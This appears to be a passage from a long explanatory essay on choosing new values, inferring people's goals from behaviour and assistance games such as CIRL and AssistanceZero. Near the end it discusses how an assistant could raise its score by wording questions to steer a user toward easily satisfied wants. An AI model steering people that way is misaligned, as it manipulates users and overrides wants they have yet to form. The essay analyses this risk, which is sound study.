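Callard concludes that the student acts on a different sort of reason, which she calls "proleptic", meaning roughly that it anticipates something. Wolfson explains that such a reason has two aspects. One is something the student can already care about, such as the grade, which gets her through the assigned listening. The other is the value of the music itself, which she will understand only if she succeeds. She can answer Anscombe's question "Why?", but she is dissatisfied with her answer. In a 2018 interview excerpted on the philosophy blog Leiter Reports, the economist Tyler Cowen read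 out Callard's claim that these reasons let someone be rational "even when you know that your reasons aren't exactly the right ones".

Callard therefore disagrees with philosophers who hold that people have reason to do only what they could arrive at by reasoning well from their current desires. She argues that learning to value something new is not a way of satisfying the values one already has.

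Wolfson objects that this account treats a reason the student has and another she lacks as a single reason. He thinks a partial grasp of music is enough to give her a reason. Perhaps a piece once absorbed her, or she saw people she admires listening intently, and she hopes to get more out of music than she can at present. That hope is an ordinary reason she has now. Similarly, someone who has eaten a good stew in a restaurant can set out to make it before he knows what making it involves.

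This is a convincing account of how people start. It explains less well why the student, when her attention wanders in a slow movement, blames her listening rather than taking this as evidence that the class is not for her. Callard describes her as aware of a defect in her own appreciation, and curiosity alone would not make her see her boredom as a defect. But Wolfson also allows that she suspects her preconceptions are wrong. On either account, she considers her present enjoyment a poor guide, and even a perfectly accurate record of what she enjoys would leave that out.

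### Deciding whether to become a parent

The student can drop the class if it disappoints her, but Paul, an American philosopher, is mostly interested in choices that are harder to undo. 1000-Word Philosophy's *Transformative Experiences* (2025) traces the following terms to her book *Transformative Experience* (2014). An experience is *epistemically* transformative if it teaches someone what something is like and she could not have learned this otherwise. It is *personally* transformative if it radically changes what it is like to be her, for instance by replacing her core preferences. People cannot always predict the direction of the change, since war, for example, leaves some people kinder and others more callous.

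In *What You Can't Expect When You're Expecting*, Paul (2015) argues that having a first child is usually transformative in both ways. She compares a prospective parent to Mary, who in Frank Jackson's thought experiment knows all the science of colour but has spent her life in a black-and-white room. When Mary first sees something red, she learns what seeing red is like. She couldn't have known beforehand whether she would find it joyful or terrifying. Paul thinks that people who have babysat and talked to parents are similarly unable to know what having their own child will be like or how they will feel about it.

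This causes trouble for the standard theory of rational choice, which tells people to maximise expected utility. For each option, they multiply the utility of every possible outcome (how much they value it) by its probability, and add up the results. Suppose a woman tries this with some invented numbers:

| Option | Utility if it goes well (probability 0.7) | Utility if it goes badly (probability 0.3) | Expected utility |
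|---|---|---|---|
| Remain childless | 60 | 20 | 48 |
| Have a child | ? | ? | ? |

If the missing utilities are 100 and 0, having a child has an expected utility of 70, so she should have one. If they are 60 and −50, it is 27, so she should not. The table already allows for uncertainty about which outcome will occur, but Paul claims that she cannot rationally fill in the missing utilities at all, even approximately. She might guess correctly, but she would have no grounds for the guess. She cannot rationally choose to remain childless by this method either, since she has nothing to compare the 48 with.

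Economists and philosophers have other rules for choosing without probabilities. One, called maximin, is to pick the option whose worst outcome is least bad. This doesn't help, because she would have to compare 20 with another question mark. Describing the outcome as "wonderful" doesn't help either. Paul gives the example of Vegemite, an Australian spread. Someone who has never tasted anything like it can consider the possibility that it is delicious, but still doesn't know how intense the pleasure would be.

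Paul's argument is about people who decide whether to have children based on what parenthood will be like for them, as guides for prospective parents encourage them to do. The argument would matter less to someone with another reason strong enough to outweigh the experience, whatever it turned out to be.

Even for the people Paul has in mind, her conclusion seems too strong. Testimony can be evidence of roughly how good an experience is without conveying what it is like. If nearly everyone who resembled the woman in temperament and circumstances was glad to have had children, she would have some grounds for a high number. Paul could reply that people differ in ways no survey records, and that a woman who followed the averages would be deciding as a stranger might decide for her.

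Personal transformation creates a difficulty that better evidence would not remove. Pettigrew spent over a decade wondering whether to adopt. He saw that some of his friends ranked time with friends above time with a child until they became parents, and then reversed the order. A table that gives each outcome a single utility cannot represent both rankings.

### Weighting past, present and future selves

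Pettigrew's solution is to treat the decision as one made on behalf of a group. In *Choosing for Changing Selves I*, a later blog post, he describes himself as a collective of selves with different values. The utility of a state *s* is a weighted average of what it is worth to each self:

*U*(*s*) = *α*₁*U*₁(*s*) + *α*₂*U*₂(*s*) + … + *α*ₙ*U*ₙ(*s*)

*U*ᵢ(*s*) is the utility of state *s* for the self at time *i*, and *α*ᵢ is that self's weight. The weights add up to 1. A state specifies both what will happen in the world and how the person's values will develop, so she can be uncertain about both. She then calculates expected utility as usual, using her present probabilities. Pettigrew averages the selves' utilities but not their probabilities. All the selves want true beliefs, so her present self can pursue that aim for all of them by following the evidence. Utilities are averaged because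 a self whose values she ignored would have grounds for complaint.

To see how much depends on the weights, suppose the student is choosing between the music class and a film class. The music class would turn her into a music lover, while the film class would leave her values unchanged. Her past self disliked violin lessons. The numbers are again invented, and we assume for simplicity that she is certain how her values will develop.

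| Self | Music class | Film class | Weights favouring the present | Weights favouring the future |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past | 2 | 6 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Present | 4 | 6 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Future | 10 | 6 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

The film class scores 6 with any weights. With the first set, the music class scores 0.4 + 2.0 + 3.0 = 5.4, so she should study film. With the second set, the music class scores 0.2 + 1.2 + 6.0 = 7.4, so she should study music.

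The formula doesn't determine which weights are right, and Pettigrew devotes the second half of his book to that question. One of his cases is Blandine, who wanted for years to play in a band but has lost all interest in music and now wants to study physics. If her past self had enough weight, she should join a band even though she no longer wants to. The calculation also requires a common scale for measuring the utilities of all the selves. Some philosophers doubt that this is possible, and if they are right, the future self's 10 and the present self's 4 can't be compared.

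Even with agreed weights and a common scale, the table leaves out part of what Callard describes. She insists that an aspirant's new values are the aspirant's own work, not a change made by someone else. The numbers would be the same if a drug or a persuasive machine had given the student her love of music.

Pettigrew also notes that the results of his rule can depend on how finely a person describes the possible outcomes. He therefore requires a description that includes everything any of her selves would ever care about. The student cannot write such a description, because she may come to care about how a pianist delays a note and doesn't yet know that there is anything there to notice.

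### Choosing to find out

In her 2014 book, Paul proposes that people can make transformative choices for the sake of discovery, which she calls "revelation". On this proposal, the woman asks whether she wants to find out what being a parent is like and who she would become, regardless of how much she would enjoy it. If she would rather not find out, it is rational for her to remain childless.

This fits the student rather well, since wanting to know what other people hear in a symphony is a sensible reason to spend a term on it. She can also say now how much she values finding out, which gives the expected-utility calculation a number to use. But almost any drastic change would reveal something, including joining a cult, and most people who value discovery would still refuse to join one. They apparently have some view about which discoveries are worth making, and the value of discovery in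 general does not explain that view. For the parent, it also seems odd to let curiosity decide when she might discover that she is miserable for twenty years.

Economists have approached the same difficulty by allowing new possibilities to be added to a decision model. Karni and Vierø (2013), in *Reverse Bayesianism*, consider someone who becomes aware of outcomes or actions she had not conceived of. In ordinary Bayesian reasoning, evidence eliminates possibilities, and those that remain keep their relative probabilities. Karni and Vierø apply a similar principle when possibilities are added. Suppose the student thought that a concert would either bore her (probability 0.6) or relax her (0.4), and then learns from a string quartet that music can also frighten her. The principle does not determine the probability of this new possibility, but if she sets it at 0.2, the old ones fall to 0.48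 and 0.32, keeping their ratio of three to two.

The old model can help build the new one only if something stays the same. Karni and Vierø quote the economist Kelvin Lancaster, who called a theory "remarkably empty" if it could make no use of a consumer's existing preferences when a new product appeared. In their own theory, attitudes to risk and the relative probabilities both stay fixed. In an earlier version of the paper, Karni and Vierø (2012) motivated the link between old and new preferences by supposing that people's preferences over the satisfaction of basic needs do not change. That is reasonable for a shopper who discovers a new kind of bread, but less so for the student, because learning to hear harmony may make the songs she used to love sound dull. She would then have changed her mind about songs she already knew, as well as become aware of something new.

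Karni and Vierø (2016) extend the approach to people who expect to make discoveries they cannot yet imagine, and who assign a utility to these in advance. This comes close to the student's hope of getting more from music than she can now conceive. But assigning a utility to something she cannot describe does not explain why she looks for it in a concert hall rather than on a sailing boat.

### Making a vague end more specific

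In *Practical Reasoning about Final Ends*, Henry Richardson (1994) argues that people can determine their ends rationally, contrary to the old maxim that they deliberate only about means. One way to do so is to make a vague end more specific. For example, the student might decide that, for her, appreciating classical music will mean being able to follow Haydn's string quartets. This is a more definite version of the same end, rather than a means to it, as buying a concert ticket would be, and it gives her something to work on.

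But she could also have specified her end as recognising composers within ten seconds, or as owning a shelf of rare recordings. Both are definite enough to act on. If being more specific than her original end is enough to make each of them rational, she could choose between them by tossing a coin, and it is unclear what deliberation contributed. *Rational Deliberation of Ends*, a dissertation, raises the problem of how to avoid specifying an end arbitrarily, and looks for an answer in Aristotle's account of practical wisdom. Part of the answer is that a person's other ends bear on the choice. Richardson likewise appeals to coherence among ends. If the student is saving for a flat, for instance, collecting rare recordings would fit badly with that.

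Coherence rules out some specifications, but it can favour the wrong ones. If the student loves quizzes, recognising composers may fit her existing ends best, and she could become very good at it without ever enjoying a piece of music. The aspirant is trying to acquire a value that may not fit her others, so coherence cannot be the only test. She can also test a specification by acting on it. If she works on the quartets for a month and finds that she looks forward mainly to the slow movements, she has a reason to revise what she is aiming at. This makes the choice less arbitrary, though she still has to judge whether to trust what she enjoys so early on.

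Richardson offered no formula for such judgements, and Garver's review of his book quotes his remark that practical reasoning "cannot be usefully formalized" as having its own logic. The formal theories represent conflict between selves, uncertainty about future values, a wish to find out and the arrival of new possibilities, but they take as given the weights, the probability of each new possibility and some fixed preferences. They have no obvious place for the student's belief that her present taste in music is defective. Giving her present self less weight would also discount her views about money and friendship, which she does not want to change. Giving less weight only to her musical taste would be closer, but someone would still have to decide when she had learned enough for it to count in full.

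## Inferring goals from behaviour in a word-spelling task

Observers can often work out what people want without asking them. Cognitive scientists model this ability as *inverse planning*, in which an observer works backwards from a person's actions to the goal that would have made those actions sensible. This reverses ordinary planning, which starts with a goal and looks for sensible actions.

The calculation uses Bayes' rule:

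P(goal | actions) ∝ P(actions | goal) × P(goal)

P(goal) is the prior, or how probable the goal was before the person did anything. P(actions | goal) is how probable her actions would be if she had that goal. The sign ∝ means "is proportional to", so the program multiplies the two numbers for each goal on its list and then rescales the results to add up to 1.

Suppose a woman leaves her office, and a program considers only two goals, the station and the supermarket, with a prior of 0.5 each. She turns left. People going to the station nearly always turn left there, so the program gives this action a probability of 0.8 under the first goal. The supermarket is quicker to reach by turning right, so the probability under the second goal is 0.3. The probability that she is going to the station is now

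(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 0.40 / 0.55 ≈ 0.73

But she may be going to the dentist, which is not on the list. Leaving a goal out gives it a prior of zero, and zero multiplied by anything is still zero. Even if she walks into the surgery and sits down in the chair, the program will infer that she is going to the station. A tiny prior would have prevented this. If the dentist had started at 0.01, five actions, each with a probability of 0.9 under that goal and 0.1 under the others, would have raised it above 0.99.

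The program therefore needs a list of goals with priors, and a theory of how people with those goals behave.

### Dots in a maze

In *Action understanding as inverse planning*, Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009) tested whether people infer goals in roughly this way. They begin with a woman who walks down a street, stops, turns round and runs back. She may be behaving erratically, have changed her mind about where to go, or have finished an errand such as posting a letter. Baker and colleagues built a model for each explanation.

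In the *fixed-goal* model, she has one destination throughout, and any detour is noise. In the *changing-goal* model, she has a certain probability of switching to another destination after each step. In the *subgoal* model, she may visit another place on the way to her final destination. The researchers compared these models with a simple heuristic based only on her latest move, in which her goal is whatever she has just moved towards.

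All three models derive the probability of an action from its value, which is minus the expected cost of reaching the goal after taking it:

P(action | goal) ∝ e^(*β* × value)

The number *β* controls how reliably people choose the best action. A move that makes the journey one step longer is about 0.37 times as likely as the best move if *β* is 1, and about 0.14 times as likely if *β* is 2.

In the first experiment, 16 participants watched a dot, described to them as an intelligent alien, travel through a simple maze towards one of three marked places, A, B or C. The animation paused partway, and the participants rated how likely each goal was. In the second experiment, another 16 saw a longer stretch of the path and judged what the alien's goal had been at an earlier point. In the third, 23 participants watched an alien make one or more complete journeys, then judged which of two routes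 it would take from a new starting point.

The table gives the correlation between each model and the participants' average judgements, where 1 would be a perfect match.

| Model | Goal at the pause | Goal at an earlier point | Route from a new start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed goal | 0.82 | 0.57 | −0.03 |
| Changing goal | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| Subgoal | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.96 |
| Latest move only | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.54 |

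The heuristic did well in the first experiment because most paths pointed to one goal from beginning to end. It failed on the more revealing paths. In some mazes, the alien walked round a wall instead of going through a gap that offered a short cut to B. Its next few moves suited A and B equally well, so the heuristic rated them about equal, but people thought A nearly twice as likely, apparently because an alien on its way to B would have used the gap. If the alien then turned towards B, people quickly switched to B. The changing-goal model reproduced this switch, while the fixed-goal model still rated A more likely because of the earlier evidence.

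In the third experiment, the changing-goal model was too flexible. If an alien made the same detour from several starting points, people concluded that it wanted to visit the place where it turned. The changing-goal model treated each detour as an arbitrary change of goal, so it predicted more arbitrary changes on the next trip. The subgoal model avoided this error, and it also avoided inferring a subgoal from every small deviation, because more complicated goals had lower prior probabilities and needed stronger evidence, such as a long or repeated detour.

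These correlations are impressive, but they measure agreement with observers. The dots followed paths that the experimenters had drawn and had no goals of their own, so the models' inferences could not be checked against real goals. No single model performed best in all three experiments, so a programmer would still have to decide which kinds of goal to allow for. In the changing-goal model, the goal changes for no reason, to another place on the same list. That could represent someone who changes her mind between A and B, but it would not explain how designer 3's idea about a hole in the floor of a train led him to redesign the toilets.

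### People who make mistakes

In these models, a person knows the best route but sometimes fails to take it by accident. But many real mistakes come from not thinking far enough ahead. Tan, Mann and colleagues (2020) modelled such mistakes in *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*. Their simulated person searches for a plan until she reaches a limit on how much she can search, carries out the partial plan she has found, and then plans again from wherever she is. The program infers her goal by considering many combinations of a goal and a partial plan and keeping those that fit what she does.

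One of Tan and colleagues' test cases is a maze with three coloured gems behind locked doors, in which each key opens one door and then disappears. A player who wants the blue gem picks up a key and immediately uses it on a door that brings her closer to the gem. She should have collected two other keys first, and now she cannot reach it. A program that assumed players always succeed would have to infer that she wanted something else. Tan and colleagues' program still infers that she wants the blue gem, because someone who wanted it and had planned only a few steps ahead would use the key there.

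In a pilot study, eight people judged the player's goal in ten such sequences, six of which contained inefficient or failed plans. The program's estimates had a correlation of 0.89 with people's average judgements. The correlation was 0.51 for the rival program, which treated mistakes as random slips, even though the researchers had given it an unfair advantage by letting it use the complete paths in its planning. In one sequence, a player turned back to fetch another key, and the rival program treated this as another slip and kept its earlier estimate.

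Eight people are too few to show much about how humans reason. The researchers also ran the program on moves made by five volunteers, which better tests whether it can find a real person's goal. Three quarters of the way through the moves, its first choice was correct 79% of the time with the three gems and 73% of the time in another task with five possible goals.

This method separates a player's goal from her competence. It infers the goal from the steps she took before she failed. But it assumes that the goal stays fixed, and it selects the goal from a short list. Tan and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, since people can pursue any number of goals.

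### Guessing a word from a few blocks

Four years later, Tan, Kang and colleagues (2024) addressed the problem of the short list in *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples*. In their task, someone spells a word by stacking lettered blocks into a tower, one at a time, and an observer tries to guess the word before it is finished. The word can be any English word of three to eight letters that the available blocks can spell, which left between 145 and 807 candidates, depending on the blocks.

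A program could apply Bayes' rule to all of them after every move. People plainly do not do this. If they see the letters N and G at the bottom of a tower, a word like "song" comes to mind, much as a kettle coming to the boil makes them think of tea. Tan and colleagues suggest that people know which parts of goals tend to go together, so one completed part brings some possible wholes to mind. They then check these few guesses against the person's behaviour. The program works as follows:

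1. After each move, it looks at the tower the person has just added to and samples a few words that would complete it, using statistics about which letters follow each other in English words. If the tower does not look like part of a word, the program considers whether she moved the block to get at one underneath.
2. For each new word, it simulates how someone trying to spell that word would have moved the blocks from the beginning.
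3. It gives each new word a weight, which is higher if the word is common and if the simulated plan explains the actual moves. It divides this by the probability of having thought of the word in step 1, so that a word does not gain weight just because it comes to mind easily.
4. It multiplies the weight of every word it was already considering by the probability of the latest move, given that word.
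5. It draws a fixed number of words from the weighted collection, merges duplicates and discards the rest. Then it waits for the next move.

Suppose someone puts I on top of N and K, and there is a loose P on the table. The program may propose "pink". If she then puts a T on top of the P, "pink" loses most of its weight, because nobody who wanted to spell it would cover the block she needed next. The word will probably disappear in step 5, even though it is still a good way to complete "ink" based on the letters alone.

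Tan and colleagues compared this program with two simpler ones. One calculated the exact probabilities for every possible word, and the other only proposed words, without checking them against the moves. The researchers recruited 100 adults in the United States, who each watched eight of 16 animated scenarios. The animations paused several times, and participants could type in new guesses or remove old ones. A correct guess earned ten cents divided by the number of guesses on the list, which discouraged participants from listing every possibility.

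To measure how well a program matched people, the researchers converted the guesses into probabilities and divided the overlap between the two sets by their combined total, counting the overlap once. Identical probabilities would score 1. If a program gives "pink" and "sink" 0.5 each, while people give "pink" and "link" 0.5 each, the score is 0.5 / 1.5, or about 0.33.

The full program's best score was 0.35, compared with 0.31 for the exact calculation and between 0.30 and 0.32 for the proposals alone. When the researchers repeatedly split the participants into two halves and compared them, the average score was 0.44. So the program came closer than the alternatives to the level at which people agree with each other, but did not reach it.

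A lead of 0.04 is small, particularly since Tan and colleagues chose the programs' settings to fit people's guesses. They also excluded 175 of the 800 sets of responses, mostly because the participant had added guesses without ever removing any. Excluding these people was reasonable because they had not followed the instructions, but it also removed the people whose responses least resembled a process that discards bad candidates.

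The pattern of errors is more convincing than the overall score. In scenarios like the one with "pink", people were considerably more accurate than the program that only made proposals, so they must have used the moves as well as the letters. In another scenario, the word was "chump", and the researchers had arranged the moves to suggest "jump" and "hump". Most people did not think of "chump" until the last step. The exact calculation gave it a substantial probability two moves earlier, because "chump" had been on its list from the start. The full program was as slow as people to guess "chump" when it kept only two candidates at a time, the setting that also best matched their guesses overall. People seem to miss an unusual goal because it doesn't occur to them, even when the evidence for it is already good.

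Considering fewer words also saves a lot of time. On a laptop, the programs took the following times per move with the faster of two planning methods:

| Program | Seconds per move | Average probability given to the correct word |
|---|---|---|
| Exact calculation over all words | 7.31 | 0.153 |
| Full program, two candidates | 0.08 | 0.177 |
| Full program, 50 candidates | 0.95 | 0.178 |
| Proposals only, two candidates | 0.0004 | 0.145 |

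With two candidates, the full program was about 90 times faster than the exact calculation and no less accurate on average, but its results varied a great deal from run to run because it sometimes failed to generate the right word. Keeping 50 candidates cut this variation by more than three quarters and still took under a second. An assistant that responds while someone is working could use such a program, whereas one that took seven seconds after every move would be useless.

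### Whether the builder had a word in mind

Tan and colleagues call this "open-ended" goal inference. The full program doesn't go through a list of possible words, but it takes its priors from the same dictionary that the exact calculation uses as its list. If the builder were spelling a word outside that dictionary, such as her cat's name, neither program would ever guess it. The study is good evidence that a program can search a large set of goals with little computation, but it doesn't establish that a program can recognise a goal nobody has put in the set.

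The study also assumes that there is a definite word to find from the first block onwards. This was true of the scenarios, because the researchers chose the word and designed the moves. But a child might stack an N on a G because she likes the look of them, then notice that she could make "song" or "wing", and decide on "wing" when she finds a W. After her first move, the program might give each word a probability of 0.5. That would be a fair forecast of what she will spell. It would be false as a claim about her intention, because it would imply that she had already chosen one of the words and the observer didn't know which.

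The man planning his mother's birthday dinner is in the same position with his guest list as the child. A probability of 0.5 for "family only" could mean that he has decided and the assistant is unsure what he chose, or that he has not decided. The assistant should respond differently in each case, because more observation may reveal a choice he has already made, but otherwise it has to wait for him to decide. A programmer could add "has not decided yet" to the list of goals, with its own predicted behaviour, such as looking at rooms of several sizes. The subgoal model shows that such additions can work, but somebody would have to think of each question that a person might leave undecided.

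### Games as programs

A grammar can describe far more goals than anyone could list, just as a few rules can generate endless sentences. In *Goals as Reward-Producing Programs*, Davidson, Todd and colleagues (2024) applied this idea to games that people invent. Participants explored a simulation of a child's bedroom full of toys and made up a single-player game with a scoring system. The researchers collected 98 usable games and translated each by hand into a short program.

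Such a program specifies what has to happen, in what order, and how many points it earns. In one game, the player has to throw a block from the rug onto the desk without stepping off the rug or breaking anything on the desk. A computer can run the program on a recording of someone playing to calculate the score. Some programs also describe how to set up the room or when the game ends.

The translations had a lot in common. The five most frequent building blocks, such as a player holding an object, made up 47.5% of all uses, but half of the 126 different building blocks occurred only once. People apparently make new games mostly from familiar parts and occasionally add one of their own.

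Davidson and colleagues then had a computer invent games. They first damaged the human games by replacing random pieces, and trained a scoring rule to tell the originals from the damaged versions. The rule used 89 features, such as whether the parts of a game were related. The computer repeatedly changed a game at random and kept the result if the collection had no game of that kind or only a lower-scoring one. Sorting games into kinds prevented the collection from filling with copies of one good game.

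Another 100 people rated some of the games without knowing where they came from. On a five-point scale, they rated the computer's games about as human-like as people's games of the same kind (the estimated difference was 0.2 points, with a standard error of 0.27). The computer's games of kinds that no participant had invented scored 1.4 points lower than the human games for human-likeness, and about one point lower for being understandable and fun to play. The raters did not agree very closely, so the small difference in the first comparison is weak evidence that the games were equally good. The new kinds of game sometimes combined sensible parts that didn't belong together, such as throwing golf balls and then arranging blocks.

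The method can therefore produce goals outside any predefined list, but it does this best when they resemble examples people have already supplied. Davidson and colleagues suggest using such programs as priors for goal inference, so that an observer could interpret a stranger's odd behaviour with a ball as a game, but they have not yet tried this.

It is harder to say how many human goals would fit this format. Every finished program is a fixed specification, but the researchers asked for games with scores and left out six that were unclear or incomplete, so the study selected goals that people could specify. Davidson and colleagues say it is not obvious how to write a program for "I want to do well in school", and suggest that a range of possible programs might represent it better than a single one. Participants could also revise their game after playing it, and the analysis used only the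 revised version, so the programs do not show how playing changed the participants' minds.

### Behaviour alone is not enough

Even with a perfect list of goals, the program would need a theory of how people with a given goal behave, which is the other half of Bayes' rule. In the first example, it assumed that people who want to reach the station tend to walk towards it. If the woman instead reliably did the opposite of what would help her, the probabilities 0.8 and 0.3 would change places, and the same left turn would lower the probability that she wants to reach the station to 0.27.

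*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves that behaviour alone cannot rule out any hypothesis about what a person wants. The paper divides a person into a reward function *R*, which represents what she wants, and a planner *p*, which turns wants into behaviour and includes all her biases. An observer sees only the resulting behaviour, *p*(*R*). For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner connects them.

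The player who used up her key on the wrong door may have wanted the blue gem and planned badly. But she would have behaved the same way if she had wanted to do exactly what she did and had planned perfectly. She might also have wanted nothing and moved this way regardless, or have wanted to avoid every move she made and been perfectly incompetent. Watching her in other mazes would not help, because each of these explanations can be extended to whatever she does there. Armstrong and Mindermann in fact assume that the observer already knows what she would do in every situation.

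Preferring the simplest explanation cannot even determine whether the person wants the gem or wants to avoid it. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that would produce a description of the wants and the planner. Any explanation has to reproduce the person's behaviour, so it can't be much shorter than a description of that behaviour. The absurd explanations are hardly any longer than that description, because they add only something like "and she wants to do whatever she does". A sensible explanation also has to describe how far she plans ahead, what she tends to forget, and so on. Reversing both what she wants and what her planner does with it gives an explanation that fits the same behaviour and is barely longer than the sensible one.

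This part of the argument depends on using a reasonable programming language, since someone could design one in which the sensible explanation is very short. The claim that sensible explanations are more complicated is also unproven, though Armstrong and Mindermann support it by pointing to how much detail a full account of human biases would need.

People nevertheless judge each other's aims and mistakes constantly, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions they did not learn from observation, and call these *normative assumptions*. One might be that someone who groans after using up her key has probably made a mistake. Adding such assumptions to the program makes most of the absurd explanations very improbable. The 2020 program for failed plans already contained one such assumption, that people try to reach their goals but think only a limited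 number of steps ahead.

The result therefore rules out inferring goals from behaviour alone, but not computational models of intention in general. Asking the person does not avoid this problem, because her answer is also behaviour, and the observer has to assume that she is sincere and knows her own goals. The shared assumptions are also less uniform than this reply suggests. Armstrong and Mindermann cite studies in which Americans and Indians explained the same conduct differently, and in which people's statements about their own values depended on the order of the questions. Anyone building a model of intention therefore has to choose whose assumptions to include.

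Language models might supply both the candidate goals and some of the assumptions. Tan and colleagues suggested in the word-blocks study that language models could show which smaller goals tend to go together, so that a program could propose goals for kitchen and office tasks as well as for spelling. Language models have also learned from many texts in which people explain what others were trying to do and where they went wrong, so they have probably picked up many of the usual assumptions and the disagreements about them. In 2026, Molinaro and colleagues proposed records that keep inferred goals separate from endorsed ones. These would be useful here because an inferred goal depends on assumptions that the person may not share, and she can correct it only if she can see that it was a guess.

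## A building assistant that is uncertain what its user wants

Unlike an observer who only infers a person's goal, an assistant has to act on its guess, and its actions affect what it finds out next. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes this situation as a game with two players, a person and a robot. Researchers now call it an *assistance game*.

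The game was a response to a simpler method, in which a robot infers someone's reward function from his behaviour and adopts it. A robot that watched a man make coffee every morning would try to get coffee for itself, when it should get some for him. The man would also be a poor teacher if he only made his coffee efficiently, because the robot would never learn where he keeps the spare supplies or what to do if someone leaves the pot on the hotplate.

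### A reward that both players share

In an assistance game, both players receive the same reward at each step:

*R*(*s*, *h*, *r*; *θ*)

Here *s* is the current situation, *h* is what the person does and *r* is what the robot does. The parameters *θ* represent what the person wants and stay fixed throughout. The person knows them, but the robot has only a probability for each possible value, which it updates with Bayes' rule as it watches her. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that the robot can play optimally by tracking only these probabilities and the current situation.

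In one of their examples, a woman and a robot make office supplies. A paperclip is worth *θ* to her and a staple 1 − *θ*, where *θ* is between 0 and 1. She goes first and can make two items. The robot then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each.

Suppose *θ* is 0.52. If she were working alone, she would make two paperclips, worth 1.04, rather than one of each, worth 1. A robot that expects her to work as if she were alone would learn that she prefers paperclips, but not how slightly, so it would make 90 paperclips, worth 46.8. If she makes one of each instead, she gives up 0.04, but a robot that expects her to teach can infer that she values the two about equally. It would then make 50 of each, worth 50. She teaches and the robot learns because this increases the reward they share, and neither has a separate instruction to do so.

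### Acting, asking and accepting corrections

The same reasoning explains when an assistant should ask a question. Suppose the man planning his mother's birthday dinner has decided on the guest list, and there is a probability of 0.6 that he wants only the family (A) and 0.4 that he wants her old colleagues too (B). Sending the right invitations earns 1 and sending the wrong ones costs 1. If the assistant acts at once, it should choose A, and the expected reward is

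0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × (−1) = 0.2

If the assistant asks first, it will certainly send the right invitations. The question takes some of the user's time, a loss of 0.1, so asking is worth 1 − 0.1 = 0.9. With these numbers, the assistant should ask unless it is at least 95% sure what he wants.

The assistant could also watch him first. If he starts comparing rooms for twelve, B becomes more probable, without his having to answer a question. Or it could draft the family invitations and let him correct them before they go out. If having to make a correction reduces the value of the outcome by 0.2, and there is a 0.4 chance that he will have to make one, this option is worth 1 − 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.92, slightly more than asking. The assistant gains by deferring to him because he will object only when the draft is wrong. An assistant that was certain he wanted A would not have this reason to let him overrule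 it.

*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) applies this calculation to assistants based on language models. Its method, REVOIR, uses a language model to list several things the user might mean and score how well each fits the conversation. REVOIR then simulates how the user would answer a question under each interpretation, and estimates how much the answer would improve the assistant's next action. The assistant asks only if asking has a higher expected value than acting, after allowing for the downsides of asking. Many earlier methods chose whichever question would most reduce uncertainty, even if the answer made no difference to the task. For example, asking the man why he chose Saturday might reveal a lot about him without changing which restaurant to book.

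In a test on household tasks, REVOIR satisfied 56–59% of users' preferences, compared with 44% for a model trained to ask clarifying questions, and it asked about a fifth as many questions. It also did better than an assistant that always asked. In another test, where users could easily correct a wrong answer, REVOIR often inferred that asking first was not worthwhile.

The users in these tests were language models, and the researchers had told each one what it was supposed to want. Every answer therefore came from a *latent intent*, a definite set of wants that existed before the assistant asked about them.

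### A question that decides its own answer

Now suppose the man has not decided on the guest list, and the wording of the question will settle it. He will say yes if the assistant writes "Shall I keep it to the family?" and also if it writes "Shall I invite her old colleagues too?" Either way, the assistant will do what he says, so the calculation still gives 0.9.

But 0.9 was supposed to measure how well the assistant would serve a want the man already had. Asking was valuable because it removed a 40% chance of getting that want wrong. Now he has no such want for the question to reveal, and the 0.9 measures only how well the invitations match an answer that the assistant's own wording produced. The two wordings lead to different dinners but get the same score, so the calculation doesn't favor either. If a family-only dinner were slightly cheaper to arrange, the assistant would have a reason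 to choose the wording that leads to it.

The assistant may still have been right to ask. The man has to decide somehow, and after answering he may want the dinner he has chosen. A designer could say that the 0.9 measures how well the assistant serves this later want. But an assistant that maximises the satisfaction of later wants can also score well by steering people towards wants that are easy to satisfy.

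Researchers have deliberately used wording to change people's answers. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) is about reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a program on people's judgements of which of two results is better. In one experiment, the researchers reworded the question so that people's answers would better fit the theory of preference built into the program. This helped the program learn a more accurate reward function under one theory, but the results were mixed under another. The researchers could check what the program learned against a correct reward function, but there is no equivalent check for the man's answer if he has not decided on the guest list.

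### Houses with a hidden blueprint

Earlier assistance games had fewer than 20 possible goals. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) introduced one with more than 10⁴⁰⁰. It is set in a version of Minecraft, a video game about building with blocks. A person builds a house, and an assistant helps without seeing the plan. They work in a grid of 11 by 10 by 10 positions, each containing one of ten types of block, including air. The parameters *θ* are the finished house. Correctly placing or removing a block adds 1 to the reward, and doing so wrongly subtracts 1.

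Laidlaw and colleagues first tried PPO, a standard method for learning by trial and error. The assistant's early attempts to place blocks were mostly wrong and lost points, so it learned to build almost nothing. They then developed AssistanceZero, which separates predicting the goal from choosing an action. A neural network predicts what the person will do next and which type of block belongs at each position, so it never has to list whole houses. A search procedure adapted from AlphaZero, a program that plays chess and Go, uses these predictions to simulate possible moves and choose one. The network then learns from what happened.

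The assistant needed a simulated person to practise with. Programs designed only to earn as much reward as possible were poor substitutes because they built much faster than people do. Other programs learned to imitate recordings of five people, but these programs made small mistakes that accumulated, and they built too slowly. Combining imitation with planning gave the best results.

Laidlaw and colleagues compared AssistanceZero with two assistants trained in ways that resemble stages of language model training. One learned to predict a builder's next action. The other learned this too, and then learned to imitate a human assistant. The table shows their results with the simulated person.

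| Assistant | Blocks the simulated person placed or removed | Share of the house built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| None | 245 | – |
| Predicts the builder | 240 | 2.3% |
| Imitates a human assistant | 241 | 2.9% |
| AssistanceZero | 179 | 26.0% |

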